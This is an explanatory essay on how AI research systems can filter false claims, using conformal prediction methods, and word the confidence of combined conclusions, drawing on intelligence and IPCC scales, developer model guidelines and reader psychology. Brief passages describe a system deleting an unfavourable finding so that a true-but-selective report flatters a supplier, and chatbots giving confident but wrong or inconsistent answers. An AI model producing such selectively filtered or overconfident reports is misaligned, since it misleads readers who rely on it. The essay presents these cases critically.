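If the certificate finding scores 0.96, the approval finding 0.88 and the insurance finding 0.70, the system removes only the insurance finding at a 20% error rate, and also removes the approval finding at 10%. At 5%, the formula requires an eleventh cut-off, but there are only ten, so the system has to delete every finding. A developer needs at least 19 labelled reports for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With 20 findings per report, that means checking 380 findings for the 5% rate or 1,980 for the 1% rate.

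The new report also has a cut-off, but it is unknown. If the report comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the ninth labelled cut-off is therefore at least 9/11, or about 82%, slightly above the required 80%. This argument doesn't assume that the scores are accurate. It also doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the developer counts whole reports, each with whatever pattern of errors it has.

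### What the guarantee leaves out

The method guarantees that a new report will keep no false claims with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, averaged over all the reports a system writes. Suppose 80% of the reports concern large companies and the rest concern small ones. If 95% of the reports on large companies and only 70% of those on small companies contain no false claims, the system still meets a 90% target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found this kind of gap when they applied the original method to AI-written biographies. Its error rate depended on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

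The guarantee also holds on average across the labelled samples a developer might have drawn. With ten labelled reports and a permitted error rate of 20%, the chance of getting a cut-off that works for fewer than 70% of new reports is up to 15%. A larger sample reduces this risk.

The guarantee also depends on new reports resembling the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that answer from supplied reference texts and found that the guarantee could fail when the new questions differed from the labelled ones. A cut-off based on reports about pump suppliers may not work for reports about software companies.

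What counts as an error depends on how claims are labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims, while *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts even an irrelevant claim as a failure. So a 90% guarantee can mean different things in different systems.

An empty report counts as a success, because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it contained enough to answer the question. When the target error rate was low, the filtered answers often contained too little to be useful.

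A partly filtered report can be worse than an empty one if it misleads the reader. Suppose a report on a supplier contains two hospitals' favourable reviews and an ambulance service's complaint of battery failures. If the system deletes the complaint because it is unsure about it, every remaining claim is true and the error-rate guarantee holds, but the supplier looks better than the evidence warrants. The system could avoid this by listing the checks whose results it removed.

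### How many claims survive

How many claims the system must delete depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. The hospital's report has 20 independent findings, each 95% likely to be true, and a permitted error rate of 10%. With perfect scores, the system could delete only the false findings and keep 19 on average. If the scores were random, it could keep only about two, because the chance that two findings are both true is about 90%.

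Actual scores fall between these extremes. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 of GPT-4's answers for each of three kinds of question. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims, and filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Filtering had to delete much less from answers to search-engine questions and maths problems, because about three-quarters of those answers had no errors before filtering.

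Cherian and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the original scoring method kept an average of only 24% of the claims. A learned combination of four scores raised the average to 39%, which still meant removing most of the claims.

In another version of the method, the allowed error rate varies from one answer to the next. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports the probability that the remaining text contains no false ones. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of errors. The guarantee can also hold separately for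 groups the developer chooses in advance, such as medical topics, rather than only on average across all questions.

The labels in this experiment are weak because GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them by comparing each claim with a reference answer, and a model also wrote many of those answers. The method also leaves the reader to decide whether the guarantee is high enough. If the hospital's conclusion needed every remaining finding to be true, a 63% guarantee would fall below all five thresholds calculated earlier for the hospital.

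Another way to keep more text is to allow a few errors. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a version that guarantees only that a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, such as 70% for biographies, but they found the gains small. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography because their scores were too poor for a stricter guarantee. Like the false-share cap, neither version guarantees a conclusion that depends on several claims all being true.

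### Keeping a conclusion only if its support survives

The original filter evaluates each claim separately, so it can delete a step in an argument and keep later steps that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model answered a maths problem by calculating the slope of a line in two ways and setting the results equal. The filter deleted the second calculation but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal gives", so the reader couldn't tell where the equation came from.

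In their version, GPT-4o draws a *dependency graph*, with arrows from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The system deletes low-scoring claims and every claim that depends on them, directly or indirectly. When the developer sets the cut-off, a labelled answer passes only if each remaining claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

In the hospital's report, arrows would run from all 20 findings to "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", so deleting any one finding would also delete the conclusion. That is right for a conjunctive conclusion but too strict for "some liability policy covers the hospital" if either the manufacturer's or the distributor's policy would be enough. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary graph has no unique way to show that either of two claims is enough. If arrows run from the claims about both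 policies, deleting one claim also removes a conclusion that the other still supports. Tolerant and convergent conclusions would have the same problem.

The table compares how much text the methods kept. The tests used different models, questions and labels, so small differences mean little.

| Method and task | Answers with no false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | about 80% | about 50% |
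| Mohri and Hashimoto, search questions | about 93% | about 75% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, maths | about 90% | about 90% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, original scores | 90% | 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, learned scores | 90% | 39% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, varying error rate | 50–85% | at least 70% in most cases |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues, maths | 90% | nearly 80% |
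| Rubin-Toles and colleagues, maths | 85% | nearly 90% |

All these answers came from older models. Newer models make fewer errors, so a filter should need to delete fewer claims to meet the same error rate.

A filtered answer can keep most of its claims and still lose its conclusion. At the 90% target, only 64% of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' error-free maths answers included a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. They then gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 5% permitted error rate, this cut the model's errors from 28% to 10%. Using answers from the original filter cut them only to 26%. Starting from a coherent partial answer seems to help a model reach a better conclusion, but the guarantee doesn't cover text the model adds after filtering.

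The approach may not transfer easily to research reports. The graphs the researchers tried to draw for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because the facts of a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also had trouble with long answers that contained many claims. A supplier report is also long, with many claims that mostly don't follow from one another, although the arrows into its final conclusion might be fairly easy to draw.

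### Choosing among whole answers

If an answer contains a bad step, a filter can remove it but can't find a better one. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave each answer intact and change which answers the system gives. A model writes 20 answers to a question. A second model goes through each answer claim by claim and estimates the chance $s_i$ that claim $i$ is correct, assuming that all the earlier ones are. The answer's score is the product

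$$S = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

These estimates can be multiplied because each one is conditional on the earlier claims. If they were perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with a score of at least 0.9 would keep the error rate within 10%. Since they aren't, the developer sets the threshold using labelled answers, as in the other methods.

The system then picks at random from the answers that pass, with "I don't know" as an extra option. If that option has a starting weight of $\beta$ and a share $q$ of the answers pass, the chance of abstaining is

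$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,q}$$

Emmenegger and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, so the system abstains 10% of the time when all 20 answers pass, 31% when five pass, 69% when one passes, and always when none pass.

Sampling and deletion both met their error targets on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On maths problems, deletion produced many incomplete answers once the target for error-free answers reached 60%. Sampling lost less, and at stricter targets the answers it did give were more likely to be complete. This is probably because a correct solution was often among the 20 samples, and the scores helped to find it.

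GPT-5.4 judged the sampled biographies better than those produced by deletion when it compared only actual answers, but worse when abstentions counted too. When the system did give a sampled biography, it was also slightly less likely to be entirely true. Deletion removes claims from most answers, while sampling gives full answers to easy questions and often none to hard ones.

A 20-item supplier report would be hard for this method. If each finding has a conditional probability of 0.95, the report scores 0.36, and rewriting it doesn't improve the evidence. Each extra claim can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the method tends to favour reports that make fewer or safer claims. It could abstain or produce a report that skips some of the hospital's requirements.

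### Whether the guarantee covers the conclusion

A filter covers the conclusion only if it treats the conclusion as one of the claims to score and label. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that joining the surviving claims into text adds no new ones. Many research systems write the conclusion last. If a developer filters the notes and the system then writes "the supplier is suitable", the guarantee doesn't cover that sentence.

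If the filter does run on the finished report, it may remove the conclusion. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number $i$. It got one power wrong, which made the total wrong too. The filter deleted both errors and left two correct steps, so the reader had to finish the calculation. A partial solution may help a student, but the hospital would get a list of findings without a conclusion.

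Even a conclusion that survives may be much less reliable than the guarantee suggests. Suppose a system writes 100 reports with a permitted error rate of 10%, and the conclusion survives in 20 of them. If ten of those conclusions are false and the other 90 reports contain no errors, the system has met its target exactly. But when a hospital receives a conclusion, there is only a 50% chance that it is true. To know how far to trust surviving conclusions, the developer has to measure what share of them are true.

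### Replacing a claim with a weaker one

A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard, which wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. "The telescope has taken pictures of such planets" would have been true and still informative.

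In their method, a model writes a series of increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim and states its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version above a threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. To measure how much information remains, Goren and colleagues count how many things a claim could describe. If $N$ people are in a database and $N_c$ of them fit the claim, its information content is

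$$I = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}$$

By this measure, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. In GPT-5.2's biographies, making claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the share of false claims by 36%, averaged over different levels of retained information. Across five models, the average reduction was 21% for biographies and 13% for a broader set of factual questions. A labelled sample can again be used to set the threshold, but the guarantee limits the share of claims that are false, not the chance that a report contains any false claims.

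*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system for answers that consist of a single claim, where deletion would leave nothing. The system samples many answers from a model and writes a claim that covers several of them. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system might add 2019 before 2016, because 2019 is closer to 2020, and write a claim that covers 2019 and 2020. It uses labelled questions to decide how many sampled answers the claim should cover.

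This approach suits an overall conclusion better than deletion does. If errors in the hospital's 20 findings are independent, the system could consider a series of increasingly weak conclusions:

| Conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|
| The supplier meets all 20 requirements | 36% |
| It meets at least 19 | 74% |
| It meets at least 18 | 92% |
| It meets at least 17 | 98% |

With a threshold of 0.95, it would state that the supplier meets at least 17 requirements. But both methods rely on the model to judge how likely each version is to be true. Judging a birthplace involves one fact, but to judge these conclusions the model would also have to account for errors that occur together, which make the tolerant versions riskier. Goren and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on individual facts, so their results don't show whether a model could choose correctly among these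 conclusions.

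## Wording the confidence of a conclusion

When a system shouldn't state its strongest conclusion without qualification, it can still give that conclusion and tell the reader how far to trust it, rather than replace it with a vaguer one. How much the reader learns then depends on how the system words the qualification.

### Six ways to write the same conclusion

Take the earlier example in which there is a 10% chance that the system has mixed up two companies, and each finding is otherwise 99% reliable. The chance that all 20 findings are true is about 74%. The system could write its conclusion in any of these forms:

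| Form | Conclusion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The supplier meets all 20 requirements. | Any sign of doubt |
| Word | The supplier is likely to meet all 20 requirements. | How likely, except roughly |
| Number | There is a 74% chance that the supplier meets all 20 requirements. | Where the doubt comes from and how firm the figure is |
| Range | The chance is between 59% and 86%. | Where the doubt comes from and which figure to plan with |
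| Condition | If the documents all belong to this company, there is an 82% chance that it meets all 20 requirements. | How likely the condition is |
| Overturning findings | The supplier appears to meet all 20 requirements. This is wrong if the documents belong to another company or if any certificate has lapsed. | How likely each problem is |

The bare statement is the easiest to use and suits a conclusion whose probability is well above the assertion threshold, but here it omits a 26% chance of error.

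A word like "likely" tells readers that a conclusion is uncertain but may not help them decide what to do. In US intelligence reports, "likely" means 55–80%. Three of the thresholds calculated earlier for the hospital were 0.64, 0.70 and 0.75, so a purchasing officer who reads "likely" can't tell whether the conclusion passes any of them. An officer who reads "74%" can see that it passes the first two and just misses the third. Numbers also let a developer check calibration later, because conclusions given a 74% probability should turn out to be true about 74% of the time.

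But "74%" suggests that the system can tell 74% from 70%, which it usually can't. The range in the table is based on assuming that the chance of having the right company is between 80% and 95%, and that each finding is then between 98.5% and 99.5% reliable. The range includes 0.75, so the officer can see that more checking could change the decision. The system has to explain what a range covers, since readers could take it for the best and worst cases or for an interval that is right 90% of the time.

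A condition is most useful when it names one thing the reader can check. The officer can compare the company number on the certificate with the one on the accounts in a minute or two. "If my sources are correct" gives her nothing to check, because it covers the whole report. A condition can also make the conclusion uninformative, as in "If all 20 findings are true, the supplier meets all 20 requirements", which would be true of any supplier.

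A list of the findings that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong shows how the conclusion depends on them, which a probability doesn't. A conjunctive conclusion fails if any of the 20 findings is wrong, so a complete list would repeat the report. The system should name the largest doubts first. In this example, the possible mix-up accounts for 10 of the 26 percentage points of doubt, while each separate finding accounts for less than one. No single wrong finding would overturn "at least 16 of the 20", so for that conclusion the system should name a shared cause that could make five findings wrong at once. For a convergent conclusion such as "the supplier is solvent", it should mention that the bank may have relied on the same accounts as the system.

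### Why likelihood and evidence need separate scales

Suppose a developer estimates how often a system's conclusions are right by checking past reports. The estimate is 75% whether three out of four conclusions were right or 300 out of 400. One more wrong conclusion would lower the estimate to 60% with the small sample but only to 74.8% with the large one.

Both estimates give the hospital the same odds if it has to decide today, but if it can wait, further checking is worth much more when the estimate comes from four reports. A reader therefore needs to know both how likely the conclusion is and how good the evidence for that figure is. Weak evidence should already have made the probability less extreme, but a reader can't tell a cautious 75% from a well-tested one by the number alone.

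The word "confidence" is confusing because people use it for both the likelihood of a claim and the strength of the basis for it. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example "I am highly confident that New England will win the Super Bowl", which in casual speech describes likelihood. In an intelligence report, "high confidence" is supposed to describe the basis for a judgement, so an analyst could have high confidence that the chance of a coup is 10%.

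### The scales that intelligence analysts and climate scientists use

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluations of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. The rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive gives analysts two sets of seven terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

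The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has a similar scale in its 2010 guidance for authors, written by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues. The table leaves out a few optional terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%.

| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
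| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

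The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A research system that copies "likely" from a climate report into a security briefing therefore changes the meaning of the claim. Ordinary readers may also understand these terms differently from either group.

The directive's ranges meet at their edges, so a finding that is exactly 95% likely, like those in the original supplier report, is both "very likely" and "almost certain". The directive has no term for chances above 99%, such as the 99.7% chance that the supplier meets at least 16 requirements. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "likely" is correct for both a 70% chance and a 99% chance. A cautious author can therefore understate a strong result and still follow the guidance.

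Both systems have a second scale, for confidence. ODNI lets analysts base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on their understanding of the topic. But the directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, and agencies have used such levels inconsistently. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The supplier report would need two sentences: "The supplier is likely to meet all 20 requirements. Confidence in this judgement is low, because the system could not confirm the company's identity." The officer could then forward only the likelihood to the hospital board.

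IPCC authors have more detailed instructions. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. This method resembles the certainty ratings in GRADE. It could mislead a research system that only counts sources, because several sources that agree may all repeat one press release.

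Vague wording also makes high confidence easy to reach. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It criticised the use of "high confidence" in an earlier report for statements that were too vague to refute easily or had little evidence behind them. An AI system could likewise attach high confidence to "the supplier seems broadly suitable".

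ODNI says that a report with several judgements should have a main message "drawn collectively from those judgments". But the directive gives no method for combining their likelihoods, and its terms are too coarse for a reader to do so. If 20 independent findings are each "almost certain", the chance that all of them are true is anywhere from 36% to 82%, which runs from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the directive's own scale. A system that keeps only the words in its notes therefore lacks the information it needs to word its conclusion. It should keep the numbers and convert them to words only when it states the conclusion.

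The directive's rules about assumptions may be more useful to research systems than its scale. Analysts should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgement. For the supplier, the assumption is that the documents belong to the right company, and a mismatched company number would be an indicator that they don't.

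### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" near every answer. This resembles the preface in Makinson's paradox, where an author admits that a particular book contains errors. The disclaimer is less informative because it is about AI in general and says only that mistakes are possible, which would be true even if the report had none.

The same line is as likely to appear beside a false conclusion as a true one, so it gives the purchasing officer no reason to trust this report less than any other. It also doesn't show which finding might be wrong or whether an error would overturn the conclusion.

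If the officer follows a general disclaimer such as "check important information", she has to go back through all 20 findings, which is the work she wanted the system to save her. The disclaimer is still honest and easy to add. A company that adds one line to a whole product can't know what each report will contain, and someone who has never used a chatbot may need the warning. Experiments are needed to measure its effect on readers.

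A disclaimer is informative when it is specific to the report, such as "On average, one finding in a report of this length is wrong, and an error in any finding would overturn the conclusion." This is almost as short as a generic disclaimer, but it gives readers an error rate and the reason it matters.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) advises models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. They should take into account how uncertain they are and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The Spec ranks the possible outcomes:

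1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Let a confident right answer be worth 1, a hedged right answer $h$, and silence 0. A hedged wrong answer costs $g$ and a confident wrong one costs $L$. With credence $c$, a confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one if

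$$c > \frac{L-g}{(L-g)+(1-h)}$$

and a hedged answer beats silence if $c > g/(g+h)$. Suppose $L$ is 9, as for the hospital's ordinary purchase, $h$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 1. The system should then stay silent below 62.5%, hedge between 62.5% and about 95%, and state the conclusion flatly above that. Without the option of hedging, the threshold for a flat statement was 90%.

These values are invented, but they illustrate when a hedge helps. "The pumps will serve the hospital well", at about 89%, fell just short of being worth asserting but is clearly worth stating with a hedge. In the original report, where errors are independent, "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" has a 36% chance of being true and should still be withheld, because adding "probably" would misstate the probability.

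OpenAI's Model Spec recommends that models by default hedge in conversational language, such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. That may suit a casual question, but a purchasing officer who needs a figure has to know to ask for one. For uncertain quantities, the Spec recommends round numbers and allows ranges. A model that is unsure of a significant part of its answer can put a qualifier beside that part or at the end. In a long report, a qualifier at the end is useful only if it names the part it qualifies.

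Another rule in the Spec is that models should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. This works for an incidental date, but if the system dropped an uncertain check and then wrote a conclusion about the remaining 19, it could mislead the hospital.

*Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document that Anthropic uses in training, puts more weight on honesty as a trait of character. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be "calibrated", which includes not conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. They also want it to be "non-deceptive", and they count technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the ways to deceive. By that standard, a report could mislead even if each finding were true and the last paragraph said only that the supplier "performed well in all our checks".

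Neither the Spec's guidance on uncertainty nor the constitution's section on honesty includes a rule for conclusions built from many claims, but their general principles apply. If Claude should convey the confidence it has, it should convey 36% for a conclusion that is 36% likely, however sure it is of each finding. The Spec also warns against drawing invalid conclusions from correct assumptions and recommends sanity checks. But a model could apply this advice to each sentence without working out how the sentences combine.

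OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the Spec in August 2026, including clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes contain nothing about combining claims. Written rules do not guarantee behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs.

### How chatbots word their answers in practice

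*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations. For this report, staff hand-annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

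The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single UK-wide answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

A hedge wouldn't have fixed that. If ID rules depend on the country and the type of election, "voters probably need photo ID" is no better than "voters need photo ID". An answer that names the place and the election can be stated with complete confidence. Similarly, adding a date to an outdated answer helps more than adding "probably". Missing conditions of this kind also made up much of the smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues found in research reports.

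Full Fact also found some inconsistent answers, including a case where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Someone who asks only once can't detect this inconsistency from the wording, because an answer that would change if the question were asked again can still sound confident. The benchmark covers short answers to public-interest questions, so it doesn't show how often the conclusions of long reports have the same faults.

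### The case against heavy hedging

Hedged wording can be as badly calibrated as blunt wording. Suppose a cautious system writes "likely" beside each of the hospital's 20 findings, although each is 95% certain. If the officer knows the intelligence scale, she will take each finding to be at most 80% certain. Assuming errors are independent, she would then calculate at most about a 1% chance that all the findings are true, when the actual chance is 36%.

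Hedging everything also hides the doubts that matter. If every sentence contains "may" or "appears to", the officer can't tell that the system is almost sure about the certificate but has real doubts about the insurance. Such hedges protect the writer more than the reader, because no later event can show that "the supplier may be suitable" was wrong.

ODNI requires intelligence reports to open with a clear main message and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary caveats among the things that make Claude annoying and less useful. They also say that being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate people is "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI prefers an answer that gives the reported reasons and adds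 that neither company has confirmed them. It rejects both an explanation without any caveat and an answer that it's hard to say and all just speculation.

Users seem to dislike both too much hedging and too much certainty. According to OpenAI, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant responded to feedback by reducing both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing." Cutting too many caveats is risky, though. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that AI tools may be inventing less while still giving wrong answers in polished, highly confident language, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

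A short conclusion can avoid both faults if it states the doubt in one place. For the supplier that the system may have confused with another company, the conclusion could read: "The supplier probably meets all 20 requirements (about 75%). The main doubt is whether the certificate and the accounts belong to the same company. If their company numbers match, the chance rises to about 80%." This gives the officer the main point first, a figure to compare with her threshold, and one check to make before she signs.

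## How readers interpret combined findings

If the report gives no probability for its conclusion, the purchasing officer has to work one out from the 20 findings. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly in experiments with marbles and bets, and have found that people often get it badly wrong.

### Guessing the chance that everything is true

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that people judge how likely a series is by how likely each event in it is. They overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. The officer reading the supplier report would therefore overestimate the chance that all 20 findings are true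 and underestimate the chance that at least one is false.

Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, repeated part of this work with numbers that happen to match the hospital's. They asked 100 people to imagine drawing a marble 20 times from a jar of 20 marbles, one of them red, and putting it back each time. If a red marble stands for an error, this is the same problem as 20 independent findings that are each 95% likely to be true.

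| Red marbles drawn | Equivalent in the report | Average guess | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 20 findings true | 61.5% | 35.9% |
| One | One false finding | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| Two or more | Several false findings | 15.2% | 26.4% |

Someone who judged findings the way these people judged marbles would think "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" is probably true, when it is probably false.

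The error can also go the other way. Yousif and Keil asked other people about a button that has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a prize each time someone presses it. The chance of at least one prize in 100 presses is about 63%, almost the same as the chance of drawing at least one red marble, but this time people guessed too high. Yousif and Keil think people see a causal connection between the presses that isn't there. So an officer who thinks the research system is bound to make a mistake sooner or later might be too pessimistic about the report. It isn't clear whether readers treat findings more like marbles or like button presses.

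People seem to overestimate the chance that two events will both happen, even after practice. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes until they had a fair idea of what each box contained. The students then estimated the chance of a particular result from two boxes, such as a solid-coloured marble from each. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average, and still 17 points too high after a second round of practice. About half the time, they rated the combined result as more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be.

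For most of the students, a weighted average predicted the estimates better than multiplication did:

$$\text{estimate} = 0.8 \times \text{lower probability} + 0.2 \times \text{higher probability}$$

For two independent findings at 60% and 95%, this gives 67%, while the correct answer is 57%. The difference grows with the number of findings. The average of twenty 95% figures is still 95%, so a reader who averages would be as sure of the whole list as of any one item. But the students combined only two events at a time, and people may well be more cautious when they see a long list.

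In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids showing the separate probabilities, and the overestimation shrank. A report could likewise list the findings' probabilities beside the conclusion. Having the system calculate and print the combined probability would be even simpler.

### Twenty findings marked "likely"

If the report uses words instead of numbers, the officer will find it even harder to combine the findings. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that people don't learn at school how to multiply "likely" by "likely".

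Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports eight studies, with 7,334 participants, of how people respond when several advisers make the same forecast. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes one of them. Participants read that two financial advisers each thought it "rather likely" that a stock would rise within a year, which was a 7 on the 10-point scale participants used for their own forecasts. More than 29% answered 8, 9 or 10, making them more confident than either adviser. Among people who saw the forecasts as numbers, only a little over 10% were more confident than either adviser, and most gave the average.

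Mislavsky and Gaertig call the first pattern "counting". They also found it with baseball games, with negative forecasts, with more than two advisers and when people bet money on their answers. The American Council on Science and Health adds in *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?* that the effect grew with the number of advisers up to about five and then levelled off. Still, about 70% of the people who read "rather likely" twice gave a forecast no higher than that, so the subtitle of Mislavsky and Gaertig's paper, which ends "Likely and Likely Is Very Likely", describes a sizeable minority.

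Suppose the supplier report marks each of its 20 findings "likely", the officer takes this to mean 70%, and the findings are independent. The table shows what averaging and counting would predict for the three kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | Correct probability | Reader who averages | Reader who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 requirements met | under 0.1% | 70% | above 70% |
| At least 16 of the 20 met | 24% | 70% | above 70% |
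| One fact, such as solvency, that 20 separate signs each make 70% likely | almost 100% | 70% | above 70% |

The last row assumes even starting odds, so multiplying the signs together gives odds of about 23 million to 1. Counting is the right instinct there, and averaging gives far too low a figure. For the first two conclusions, both habits give the officer much too high a figure, and counting is worse.

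These predictions are an extrapolation, because Mislavsky and Gaertig's advisers all forecast the same event, while the hospital's findings concern 20 different things. An officer who reads that the certificate is likely to be current and the insurance is likely to be adequate may not combine these findings the way she would combine two opinions about one stock.

The phrasing of the doubt matters as well as its size. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, repeated the stock experiment with 597 people and added two phrases. On average, people took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" about 52%. Yet they thought the rise more likely when a second analyst also said "a chance", and less likely when a second analyst also said "not completely certain". Teigen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether a phrase points towards the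 event or away from it. They also found a weaker effect of the same kind for numbers, so using numbers doesn't entirely remove the problem.

Even if two AI systems had the same credences, one that keeps writing "it is not completely certain that" could make a sound supplier look doubtful, while one that keeps writing "likely" could make a doubtful supplier look sound.

### Whether readers allow for shared sources

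People can reasonably become more confident after a second forecast if the second adviser has new evidence. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people consider this. Their 241 participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning a doubles match, first after one scout's forecast and again after a second scout had made the same forecast. Sometimes each scout had watched a different player, so the second forecast contained new information, and at other times both scouts had watched both players.

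On a nine-point scale, people became more extreme by an average of 0.38 points when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 when they had the same evidence. They became more extreme by 0.45 points when the forecasts were in words and 0.15 when they were in numbers. So people responded to whether the evidence was separate, but the choice between words and numbers made nearly twice as much difference. In a second experiment, where the scouts' forecasts differed slightly, the choice between words and numbers again had the larger effect, but by a smaller margin.

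Strueder and Windschitl made it very clear which scout had watched whom. In earlier research, people had to infer how much the advisers' information overlapped, and they largely ignored the overlap. Readers are likely to do the same when a research report doesn't mention shared sources. When an AI system identifies that two findings share a source, it should therefore say so next to them.

Agreement also raises people's trust when they are actively checking claims. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article with four tools: an automatic checker, an AI chat, a table and a chart builder. Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its outputs were inconsistent. Losing trust in an inconsistent AI is sensible, but two of the four tools relied on AI and all four used the same dataset,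 so a fault in the data could have made them all agree on a wrong answer.

### What the model knows and what the reader infers

The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are (UC Irvine, 2025). A model can have a fairly good internal estimate of whether its answer is right, but readers see only the text, which may sound equally sure either way. When the researchers added phrases expressing uncertainty to the explanations, people became better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

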